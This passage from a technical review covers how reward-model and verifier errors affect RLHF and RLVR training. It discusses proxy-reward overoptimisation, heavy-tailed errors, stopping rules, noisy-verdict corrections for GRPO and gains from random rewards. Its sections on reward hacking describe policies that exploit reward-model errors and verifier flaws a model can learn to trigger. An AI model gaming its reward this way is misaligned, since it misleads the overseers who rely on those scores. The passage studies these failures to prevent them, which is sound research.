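The recovery depends on every flawed response getting the same bonus. If some errors are far larger than others, choosing the highest score selects the response with the largest error rather than the best of the flawed ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−*tx*). They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true quality, then as the score required for selection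 keeps rising, the average quality of the selected responses ends up no better than that of responses picked at random.

RLHF usually limits how far the policy moves by penalising its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy, which is the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the new policy's responses. This penalty may not help when the errors have heavy tails. Suppose an error above *x* has probability 1/*x*² under the base policy. The new policy draws 0.1% of its responses from those with errors above 10,000 and otherwise follows the base policy. The average score then rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01. With a threshold of a million and 0.001% of responses, the score rises by the same amount and the divergence is about 0.00015. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence, while nearly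 all its responses, and so its true quality, are much as before. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.01 could raise the average error by at most 0.14.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. They concede that real errors probably depend on quality. They also note that the harmful policies are only one family among many high-scoring ones, so training might not find them.

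Their measurements of two open reward models were mostly reassuring. Scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms) and raise the average score by about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and results from two models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters are weak evidence about larger or later ones. Giving the reward a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, rules out heavy tails but not the problem with action C.

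### Goodhart's law in decision processes

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimizing a proxy reward can help at first and do harm later. As in the argument about unhackable pairs, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit numbers, and each reward rises in one fixed direction. The points fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies.

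A learner that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. At a face of the solid the learner has to turn and follow the face, and its new direction may lower the true reward. A bandit with three actions is enough to show this:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
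| True reward | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

A learner that starts by choosing X, Y and Z with equal probability has a true reward of 0.47. Steepest ascent on the proxy moves probability from Z to X and Y, and X gains twice as fast as Y. When Z reaches zero, X has 56% and Y has 44%, and the true reward is 0.67. After that, the learner can raise the proxy only by moving probability from Y to X, so it ends up always choosing X, with a true reward of 0.4, which is lower than at the start.

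The same picture gives a rule for stopping. Suppose the designers know that the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ from the proxy's. If the learner moves at an angle φ to the proxy, every possible true reward rises as long as φ + θ is below 90°. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is its steepest possible slope times cos φ, so the learner should stop as soon as

gain in proxy per unit of distance < sin(θ) × steepest possible slope.

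(The preprint's pseudocode mistakenly reverses this inequality.) In the example, θ is 47°, and the rule stops the learner exactly where Z reaches zero. The rule would let the learner continue only if the designers were sure θ was below 11°.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward falls in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random decision processes. They made proxy rewards by blending the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Almost every proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but most of these did not produce a drop in the true reward.

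Early stopping prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule guards against the worst true reward within the angle θ, and the actual one is usually less adverse. In the bandit, it stops at 0.67 when 1 is possible. If the designers underestimate θ, they also lose the guarantee.

### When the corruption could be anything

The stopping rule requires some knowledge of how far the proxy can be from the true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove in their "no free lunch" theorem, mentioned earlier, that no learner can do well without any such knowledge when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and errors can differ from state to state.

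The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If a state's true reward is *r* in the first world, it is 1 − *r* in the second, and the errors in the second world are such that the learner observes the same rewards in both. It must therefore behave in the same way. If its true total over T steps is G in the first world, it is T − G in the mirror world. Let M be the highest possible total in the first world and *m* the lowest. The regrets are then

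M − G in the first world, and (T − *m*) − (T − G) = G − *m* in the mirror world.

The two regrets add up to M − *m*, so at least one of them is (M − *m*)/2 or more. Taking the world where M − *m* is largest shows that every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. For example, a robot that sees a high reward in the shower and a low one for baking cakes cannot tell which reading is corrupt.

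Wang and colleagues avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming that each observed reward is a fresh draw from a known confusion matrix. With two possible rewards, J has the opposite sign in the mirror image, so a learner that knows the matrix can rule the mirror image out. Persistent errors break this assumption because each state has its own matrix. To know all those matrices, the learner would have to know where the errors are, which it can't work out from an average error rate.

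Everitt and colleagues show that a Bayesian learner that tries to allow for corruption can have nearly the maximum regret, even under the assumptions that only a limited number of states are corrupt and high rewards are plentiful. They suggest giving the learner other evidence about the reward, or making it choose at random among good options, which they call quantilisation. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 states show a reward of 1 but are worth 0, while 190 are truly worth 0.9. A learner that maximises the observed reward goes to a corrupt state. One that picks at random among the top 200 does so only 5% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.855. Its coverage coefficient relative to a random choice among all 1,000 states is only 5.

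### The rise and fall of the true reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far developers could optimise a learned reward before it did harm. Human judgments are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against them, and tracked the gold score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

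*d*·(α − β*d*) for best-of-N sampling,

*d*·(α − β·log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls. They chose that formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and milder declines.

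Normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, because expected quality would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better in the training data, but length may help only up to a point. If they are right, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons of the policy's own responses should help. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula predicts that splitting the same distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds β*d*·log *k* to the gold score.

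In their experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Similar curves appear even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the language model directly on comparisons.

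Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the rewards of different responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL budget, and *p* the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true reward over the base policy is then at most

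σ·√(2·min{ K, log(1 + 2*p*M) }).

The first term in the minimum applies because a policy that moves K nats can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K). The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2*p*M are relevant. The data contain no information about the rest, so at best the policy picks the best of the relevant ones. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of the bound. Developers should therefore let the KL budget grow in proportion to log M. Data have steeply diminishing returns. In the formula's leading term, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons takes about 10¹² comparisons.

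They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, even when noise had flipped a third of the labels. A fit to log M was nearly as good, and slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest proxy. Because the tests used new prompts and responses, the gains also depended on how well the reward model generalised, which the theory reduces to a single number, *p*. The results therefore support the shape of the formula more than the theory's explanation for it.

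### Which penalty to use

Best-of-N sampling has a built-in limit, because it can make any response at most N times as likely as before. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and so its average error is at most √(N × mean squared error). This term grows with N. Another term, for the chance that no good response is among the candidates, shrinks roughly as cov/N, where cov is the coefficient of the policy that best-of-N is trying to match. Huang and colleagues show that for rewards between 0 and 1, the best compromise gives a regret of about

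(cov × mean squared error)^(1/3),

ignoring logarithms. The lower bound for all methods has a square root in place of the cube root. For a coefficient of 2 and an error of 0.001, the two are 0.13 and 0.045 before constants. They also prove that the gap is real: in some cases best-of-N has the slower rate whatever the value of N.

Their remedy penalises the χ² divergence, which equals half of (coverage coefficient − 1), and so limits exactly the quantity in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. With a penalty weight *w*, the two kinds of penalty lead to these policies:

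KL: base probability × e^(score/*w*), rescaled to add up to 1,

χ²: base probability × max(0, (score − τ)/*w*), with τ chosen so that the total is 1.

The exponential lets a high score overwhelm a tiny base probability, whereas the χ² policy grows only linearly with the score. In the bandit with actions A, B and C, the policies choose the worthless action C this often:

| Penalty weight *w* | KL | χ² |
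|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 20% |

With the right weight, the χ² policy achieves the square-root rate, and generating more candidates never pushes it below its guarantee. For some problems, no weight gives the KL policy the same guarantee. Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and their own method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the χ² method's accuracy hardly fell. But the right weight depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, and developers usually know neither, so they have to tune the weight.

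Errors can also build up within a single response. Some methods use a process verifier, which scores partial answers as the model writes them. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, note that small errors in these scores can compound into complete failures when standard generation methods are used. They prove that letting the model go back at random and rewrite earlier parts makes it more robust to the verifier's errors.

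### Why a more accurate reward can teach worse

Developers often compare reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that they rank correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this is a poor guide to how fast a policy will learn. Suppose a policy gives two responses with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*. The policy gradient that shifts probability towards the first is

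*q*(1 − *q*)·(r₁ − r₂),

which depends on the gap between the rewards as well as on their order. At *q* = ½ it is 0.25 for rewards of 1 and 0, but 0.0025 for rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still teach slowly, if it keeps most of its range for responses that the policy hardly ever gives.

Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the reward has low variance over the policy's own responses. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this lower bound ten times as long. In a simplified model with a separate parameter for each response, they also construct a perfectly accurate reward that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The same reward model can have high variance for one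 policy and low variance for another, so no single ranking of reward models suits every policy.

They tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again with a large reward model as the ground truth. Learned rewards with variances of 0.31 to 0.63 raised the true reward much faster than a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.11, even though the learned rewards ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. The ground truth had a variance of only 0.26, and in the first couple of passes through the data one learned reward did better than training on the ground truth directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of reward models, since one of the few they compared was built to combine perfect accuracy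 with low variance.

The early advantage of an inaccurate reward does not last. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal, because only the ranking of the samples matters.

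## How does random verifier noise affect language-model training, and can it be corrected?

Many mathematics and programming tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier compares a model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against unit tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Verifiers make many mistakes, although developers often treat their verdicts as exact. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate *a* of 10.4% and a false-positive rate *b* of zero. For a language model acting as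 the verifier, *a* was 16.2% and *b* was 33.6%. J was therefore about 0.90 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

Some verifier errors follow patterns that a model can learn to trigger. The theory and most of the experiments below concern random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is right.

### What noise does to a GRPO update

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and the verifier scores each one. The advantage of answer *i* is

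Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

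Training can also include the KL penalty used in RLHF, with weight β, and clipping, which stops updates from pushing a probability further once it has moved by more than, say, 20% since the model wrote the answers. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

Let *p* be the model's success rate on a prompt. An answer with true reward r has an average observed reward of *b* + J·r, and the group averages μ = *b* + J·*p*. Subtracting the mean removes *b* and leaves J·(r − *p*), so the expected gradient of Dr. GRPO is J times the clean one. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which noise changes from σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) to σ′ = √(μ(1 − μ)). In a large group, noise therefore multiplies the average advantage by

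J·σ/σ′.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise always weakens the signal, so this factor is below 1. Its size depends on how often the model solves the prompt. At *a* = *b* = 0.3, where J is 0.4, the factor is 0.40 for a prompt that the model solves half the time, 0.25 at a success rate of 10%, and 0.09 at 1%. GRPO normally gives rare successes a large weight because the rewards in their group have a small standard deviation. False verdicts raise the standard deviation, which removes most of that weight.

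### Why the obvious correction cancels

For rewards of 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues' surrogate reward is (observed reward − *b*)/J. It has no effect in GRPO, which normalises rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes *b*, and J scales the remaining difference and the standard deviation equally, so their ratio stays the same. A correction has to come after the normalisation or replace it.

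Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, and apply both after normalisation. The backward correction uses the surrogate reward to estimate the clean policy gradient without bias. It needs both *a* and *b*, and the variance of the surrogate reward grows as J shrinks, as in Q-learning. At *a* = *b* = 0.45, that variance is 24.75, although the true reward is only ever 0 or 1.

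The forward correction reweights the terms of the gradient and needs only *a*. Suppose an accepted answer gets the weight *a* and a rejected one *a* − 1. The average weights are then

(1 − *a*)·*a* + *a*·(*a* − 1) = 0 for a correct answer,

*b*·*a* + (1 − *b*)·(*a* − 1) = −J for a wrong one.

Both equal J·(r − 1). Adding the same constant to every answer's weight doesn't change the expected policy gradient, because the answers' probabilities always sum to 1, so the expected gradient is J times the clean one. The weights never exceed 1 in absolute value, so at *a* = *b* = 0.45 the variance is only 0.25.

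The forward correction does not recover information that the noise destroyed. At those rates, its signal and standard deviation are both a tenth as large as the backward correction's, so averaging out the errors takes just as many answers. In practice, it helps because no single update is very large. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

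El Mansouri and colleagues replace the normalisation. For Dr. GRPO they use the surrogate reward and subtract the group's mean, which gives an unbiased gradient. For GRPO they also need the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. They estimate its square by taking the variance of the surrogate rewards and subtracting the part due to verdict errors:

Z = var(r̂) − [*p̂*·*a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p̂*)·*b*(1 − *b*)]/J²,

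where r̂ is the surrogate reward and *p̂* its average over the group. They then divide by √Z. The estimate is unbiased but very noisy in small groups. At *a* = *b* = 0.3, a group of five with one accepted answer gives Z = −0.06, although no variance can be negative. With two accepted answers Z is 0.56, more than twice the largest variance that a reward of 0 or 1 can have. The algorithm replaces negative values with a small positive number.

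All these corrections are affine functions of the same verdict. If every prompt has the same error rates, the expected gradient for each prompt already points in the right direction without correction, so the corrections change only the size of the updates and the amount of noise in them. In Dr. GRPO, for example, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate and multiplying the KL penalty by J. Corrections could do more if they used separate error rates for different kinds of prompt, because they would restore the balance between prompts with accurate and inaccurate verdicts. El Mansouri and colleagues leave this to future work.

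### Gains with injected noise

The cleanest test starts with an accurate verifier and flips its verdicts at known rates. El Mansouri and colleagues did this on GSM8K with two small models and Dr. GRPO. They flipped each answer's verdict separately, with *a* always 0.1 higher than *b*. The table gives accuracy in % after ten passes through the data:

| J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
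|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

On MATH, a harder set of problems, three larger models gained between 0.5 and 6.7 points.

The correction helped in every row, but it is unclear whether it did so by removing noise. The corrected Llama model beat the one trained without noise by up to 5 points, which noise removal cannot explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that the change of scale happened to suit this model. Their optimiser, AdamW, is largely unaffected by the overall size of the gradient, so the main remaining difference is a lighter KL penalty. Developers can also get this by lowering β, without knowing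 *a* or *b*, but the paper does not include that comparison.

Cai and colleagues' forward correction has also done well with injected errors. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it when the verifier wrongly rejected answers in certain formats.

### Gains with real verifiers

With real verifiers, someone first has to measure the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions, corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted how often an existing reward model misjudged them. They counted a positive score as a 1 and a negative score as a 0. The final accuracies (in %) with Dr. GRPO were:

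| Reward model | *a* | *b* | J | Model and task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.59 | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.46 | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 64.0 | 68.5 |
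| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B, APPS (coding) | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.24 | Llama-3.2-1B, APPS (coding) | 8.6 | 8.7 |

With about 750 correct and 750 corrupted answers, the paper's bound puts the estimate of *J* within 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence. The bound covers only sampling error. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than an altered number, in which case the true *b* is higher than the estimate.

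The GRPO experiments give an idea of how much these scores vary by chance. One version used the surrogate reward but kept the ordinary normalisation, so by the paper's argument it makes the same updates as the uncorrected version. With Llama3.1-8B-ORM as the verifier, it scored 72.8%, the uncorrected version scored 76.5%, and the full correction, which divides by √Z, scored 79.1%. If the first two methods are identical, the 3.7-point gap between their scores is random variation between runs, although El Mansouri and colleagues take it as evidence that correcting the mean alone does harm. Most of the gains in the table are smaller than this gap.

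Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gain 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Cai and colleagues estimate *a* during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rules rejected. Rechecking about 10% of them is enough.

Developers can also use the second opinion to correct the verdict. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which consults a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters whenever the rules reject an answer. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The gain matches that from correcting the gradient, but developers don't need to know the error rates or assume that errors are random. When the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes, so that errors weren't random, the forward correction failed even with the true noise rates.

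### Learning, drift and collapse

If random noise leaves the expected direction of each update unchanged, training should still reach the right answer, but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea as a differential equation. It treats each prompt as a bandit problem whose actions are the model's recurring ways of solving the prompt. The simplest version has only two actions, a right one with probability *p* and a wrong one.

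The model's parameter is the log-odds *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). By the earlier formula for the policy gradient with two responses, with advantages in place of rewards, the expected push on *z* is

*p*(1 − *p*)·(average advantage if right − average advantage if wrong) = *p*(1 − *p*)·J/σ′.

A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. With learning rate η, the success rate therefore follows

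d*p*/d*t* = η·(J/σ′)·[*p*(1 − *p*)]².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome:

- if J is above 0, *p* rises towards 1;
- if J is 0, there is no systematic change, only random drift from sampling a limited number of answers;
- if J is below 0, *p* falls towards 0.

A prompt that the model never solves stays unsolved even with a perfect verifier, because there is no success to reinforce. When a prompt has several right and wrong solutions, the sign of J still determines whether training favors right or wrong solutions, but the right solution that was most common at the start displaces the others.

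Rad and colleagues sum up the case of positive J as "rate, not fate". Noise changes the speed of learning and not its destination. They estimate that at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps, but their own equation implies a growing delay. Near the end of training, the error rate 1 − *p* falls as

4/(η²J·*t*²) if *a* = 0,

√(*a*(1 − *a*))/(ηJ·*t*) if *a* is above 0.

With a perfect verifier, training takes 20/η units of time to reach an error rate of 1% and 200/η to reach 0.01%. When *a* = *b* = 0.1, it takes 37.5/η and 3,750/η. This noise less than doubles the time needed to reach 1%, but it multiplies the time needed to reach 0.01% by almost 19.

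### The coding experiments

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. They flipped verdicts independently at random, trained for two passes through the data (1,410 steps), and averaged five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

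| J | *a* | *b* | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The changes have the predicted signs, but the collapse is larger than predicted. A J of −0.1 should change the model more slowly than a J of 0.3, yet the model collapsed almost completely. Rad and colleagues suspect that answer length is part of the reason. As the model gets worse, it may write answers that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

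The two rows at J = 0.3 differ because σ′ differs. When a model is mostly wrong, a verifier with many false positives accepts most answers in a group at random, while one with many false negatives accepts very few, all of them right. At a success rate of 12.8%, J/σ′ is 1.56 for the verifier with many false negatives (*a* = 0.7) and 0.68 for the one with many false positives (*b* = 0.7). Rad and colleagues connect the result to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict an advantage for the verifier with *a* = 0, which did worse here. The equation itself implies that false positives do more harm while *p* is below one half and false negatives do more harm above it.

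The experiments support the role of J's sign more strongly than they support "rate, not fate". After 1,410 steps, the gains were still roughly proportional to J. This is equally consistent with slower learning toward the same final performance and with lower final performance, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end.

### Does noise only change the speed?

Other experiments with random flips disagree about how much harm they do. Scores are in %, with the result without noise first:

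| Study | Model and task | Verdicts that flip together | Training | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | All answers to a question | PPO | 75.9 → 72.0 at 40% flips |
| Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Qwen3 8B, MBPP (short Python tasks) | All answers in a group | GRPO, about 260 steps | 89.0 → 87.0 at 30% flips |
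| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | All tests for one answer | GRPO, final checkpoint | 88.4 → 86.3 at 10% flips |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | One answer | GRPO, 1,410 steps, no KL penalty | 20.8 → 18.6 at *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | One answer | Dr. GRPO, 10 epochs, β = 0.01, no clipping | 65.7 → 50.2 at *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.3 |

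The figures for Lv and colleagues come from Gupta and Joshi. Plesner and colleagues' scores are the average share of unit tests passed, minus small penalties for bad formatting.

One cause of the disagreement is whether noise flips all the verdicts in a group together or each verdict separately. When a whole group is flipped, every reward r becomes 1 − r, and every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. At a flip rate *f*, the average advantage is therefore exactly (1 − 2*f*) times the clean one. Separate flips also distort the comparison within the group. If the model solves a prompt 95% of the time and 10% of verdicts are flipped, group flips multiply the average advantage by 0.80, while separate flips multiply it by 0.50.

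Separate flips also create false contrasts between answers. If all eight answers are right, a clean verifier gives them zero advantage, and so does one that flips the whole group. With separate flips at 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one right answer is marked wrong. If exactly one is, its advantage is −2.65, while the other seven get +0.38 each. The resulting updates average out over many groups, but they keep disturbing a model that has nothing left to learn from the prompt. This is probably why Plesner and colleagues found that 10% noise on separate answers lowered the score about as much as 30% noise on groups. But most of their comparisons between types of noise rest on one or two runs.

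The result for group noise is very uncertain, with three to six runs per setting and a validation set of only 90 problems. At 20% flips, the average score was within one point of the clean score, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

Real verifiers probably fall between the two types of noise. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt, although some of this may only reflect how hard the prompt is.

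### KL penalties, clipping and budgets

A KL penalty changes the theory, because it pulls the model back towards its starting point while the reward pulls it forward. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the two balance, and that this point depends on J. With a KL penalty, noise therefore does affect the final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues derive how the success rate changes when the model fully optimises the penalised objective at each round:

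new *p* = 1 / (1 + [(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀]·e^(−J/(βσ′))),

where *p*₀ is the original model's success rate. They prove that with noise the success rate settles at a strictly lower value.

The size of this effect depends on β. For a prompt with *p*₀ = 0.1 and a verifier with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, so that J = 0.1, the success rate settles at about 23% when β = 0.2, compared with almost 100% without noise. At β = 0.01, the value in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, the formula gives more than 99.99% despite the noise. If the formula is a fair guide to real training, the penalty alone therefore can't explain losses of up to 31 points. A fixed training budget is a more likely cause, because ten passes through the data end long before training would reach the formula's limit.

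The lack of clipping may also have contributed. El Mansouri and colleagues ran a 50-step comparison with Llama-3.2-1B, in which ordinary clipping raised the accuracy of uncorrected training by about 6 to 7 points at each of three noise levels. Very tight clipping lowered it. They did no runs without noise, so it is unclear whether clipping helps with noise in particular or helps this model in general. With ordinary clipping, the correction still added 4 to 8 points.

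In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more computation closes the accuracy gap, as it should if budgets explain the losses. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with GRPO, varying the number of answers per prompt. The gap persisted, and the returns to extra computation diminished sharply. They conclude that computation can't replace an accurate verifier.

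This is stronger evidence against Rad and colleagues' suggestion that more answers per prompt make up for noise than against their equation. More answers reduce the random scatter of each update but don't change its average, which still contains the factor J/σ′. Even with infinitely many answers per prompt, a model trained with noise would be behind one trained without it after any given number of updates. Testing whether the gap ever closes requires much longer training.

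Mitsuhashi and colleagues also found that false negatives did more harm than false positives, whereas Rad and colleagues found the opposite. The equation is consistent with both results. False positives should do more harm when a model fails most problems, as Rad and colleagues' model did on its coding problems. GSM8K is much easier, and if the models solved most of the training questions, false negatives should do more harm.

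### Why some models collapse

The equation cannot explain every failure. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B learned well at a 40% flip rate and learned nothing at 50%, as the equation predicts when J is 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower progress.

The equation describes the average update on one prompt at a time. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and the random part of each update can damage abilities that the reward does not measure. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues saw something like this when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on noisy mathematics rewards without correction. The model's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

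Pretraining also seems to affect tolerance to noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama models under noisy rewards and other kinds of weak supervision. Qwen2.5-Math had seen an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text before RL. When the researchers gave a Llama model further pretraining on mathematics, it began to behave like Qwen during RL. Tolerance to noise may therefore depend more on how much of the skill the model already has than on the RL algorithm.

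### Gains from random rewards

At J = 0, the verdict carries no information, and the expected update without clipping is zero. Yet Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

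Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. If a word has probability 0.9 and the limit is 20% in each direction, clipping stops updates from lowering the probability further once it reaches 0.72. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops updates from raising it. Random updates in both directions therefore add up to a drift towards what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps it solve problems. For a model with less useful habits, the same drift would have little effect or do harm.

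A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If this explanation is right, training on random rewards mainly makes it easier for the model to recall memorised answers.

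The third group calculates that the drift from clipping is too small for a model to learn anything from it. The group also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the models' strength. The three groups used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so their results do not settle the question.

Contamination best explains why the gains fade on new problems, but it cannot easily explain gains in other model families. The clipping account fits the differences between models. It also predicts some drift whenever training uses clipping, but Rad and colleagues used clipping and found a gain of only 0.6 points at J = 0 on coding problems. Both accounts may be partly right, since a drift towards familiar answers would help most when those answers include the test's solutions.

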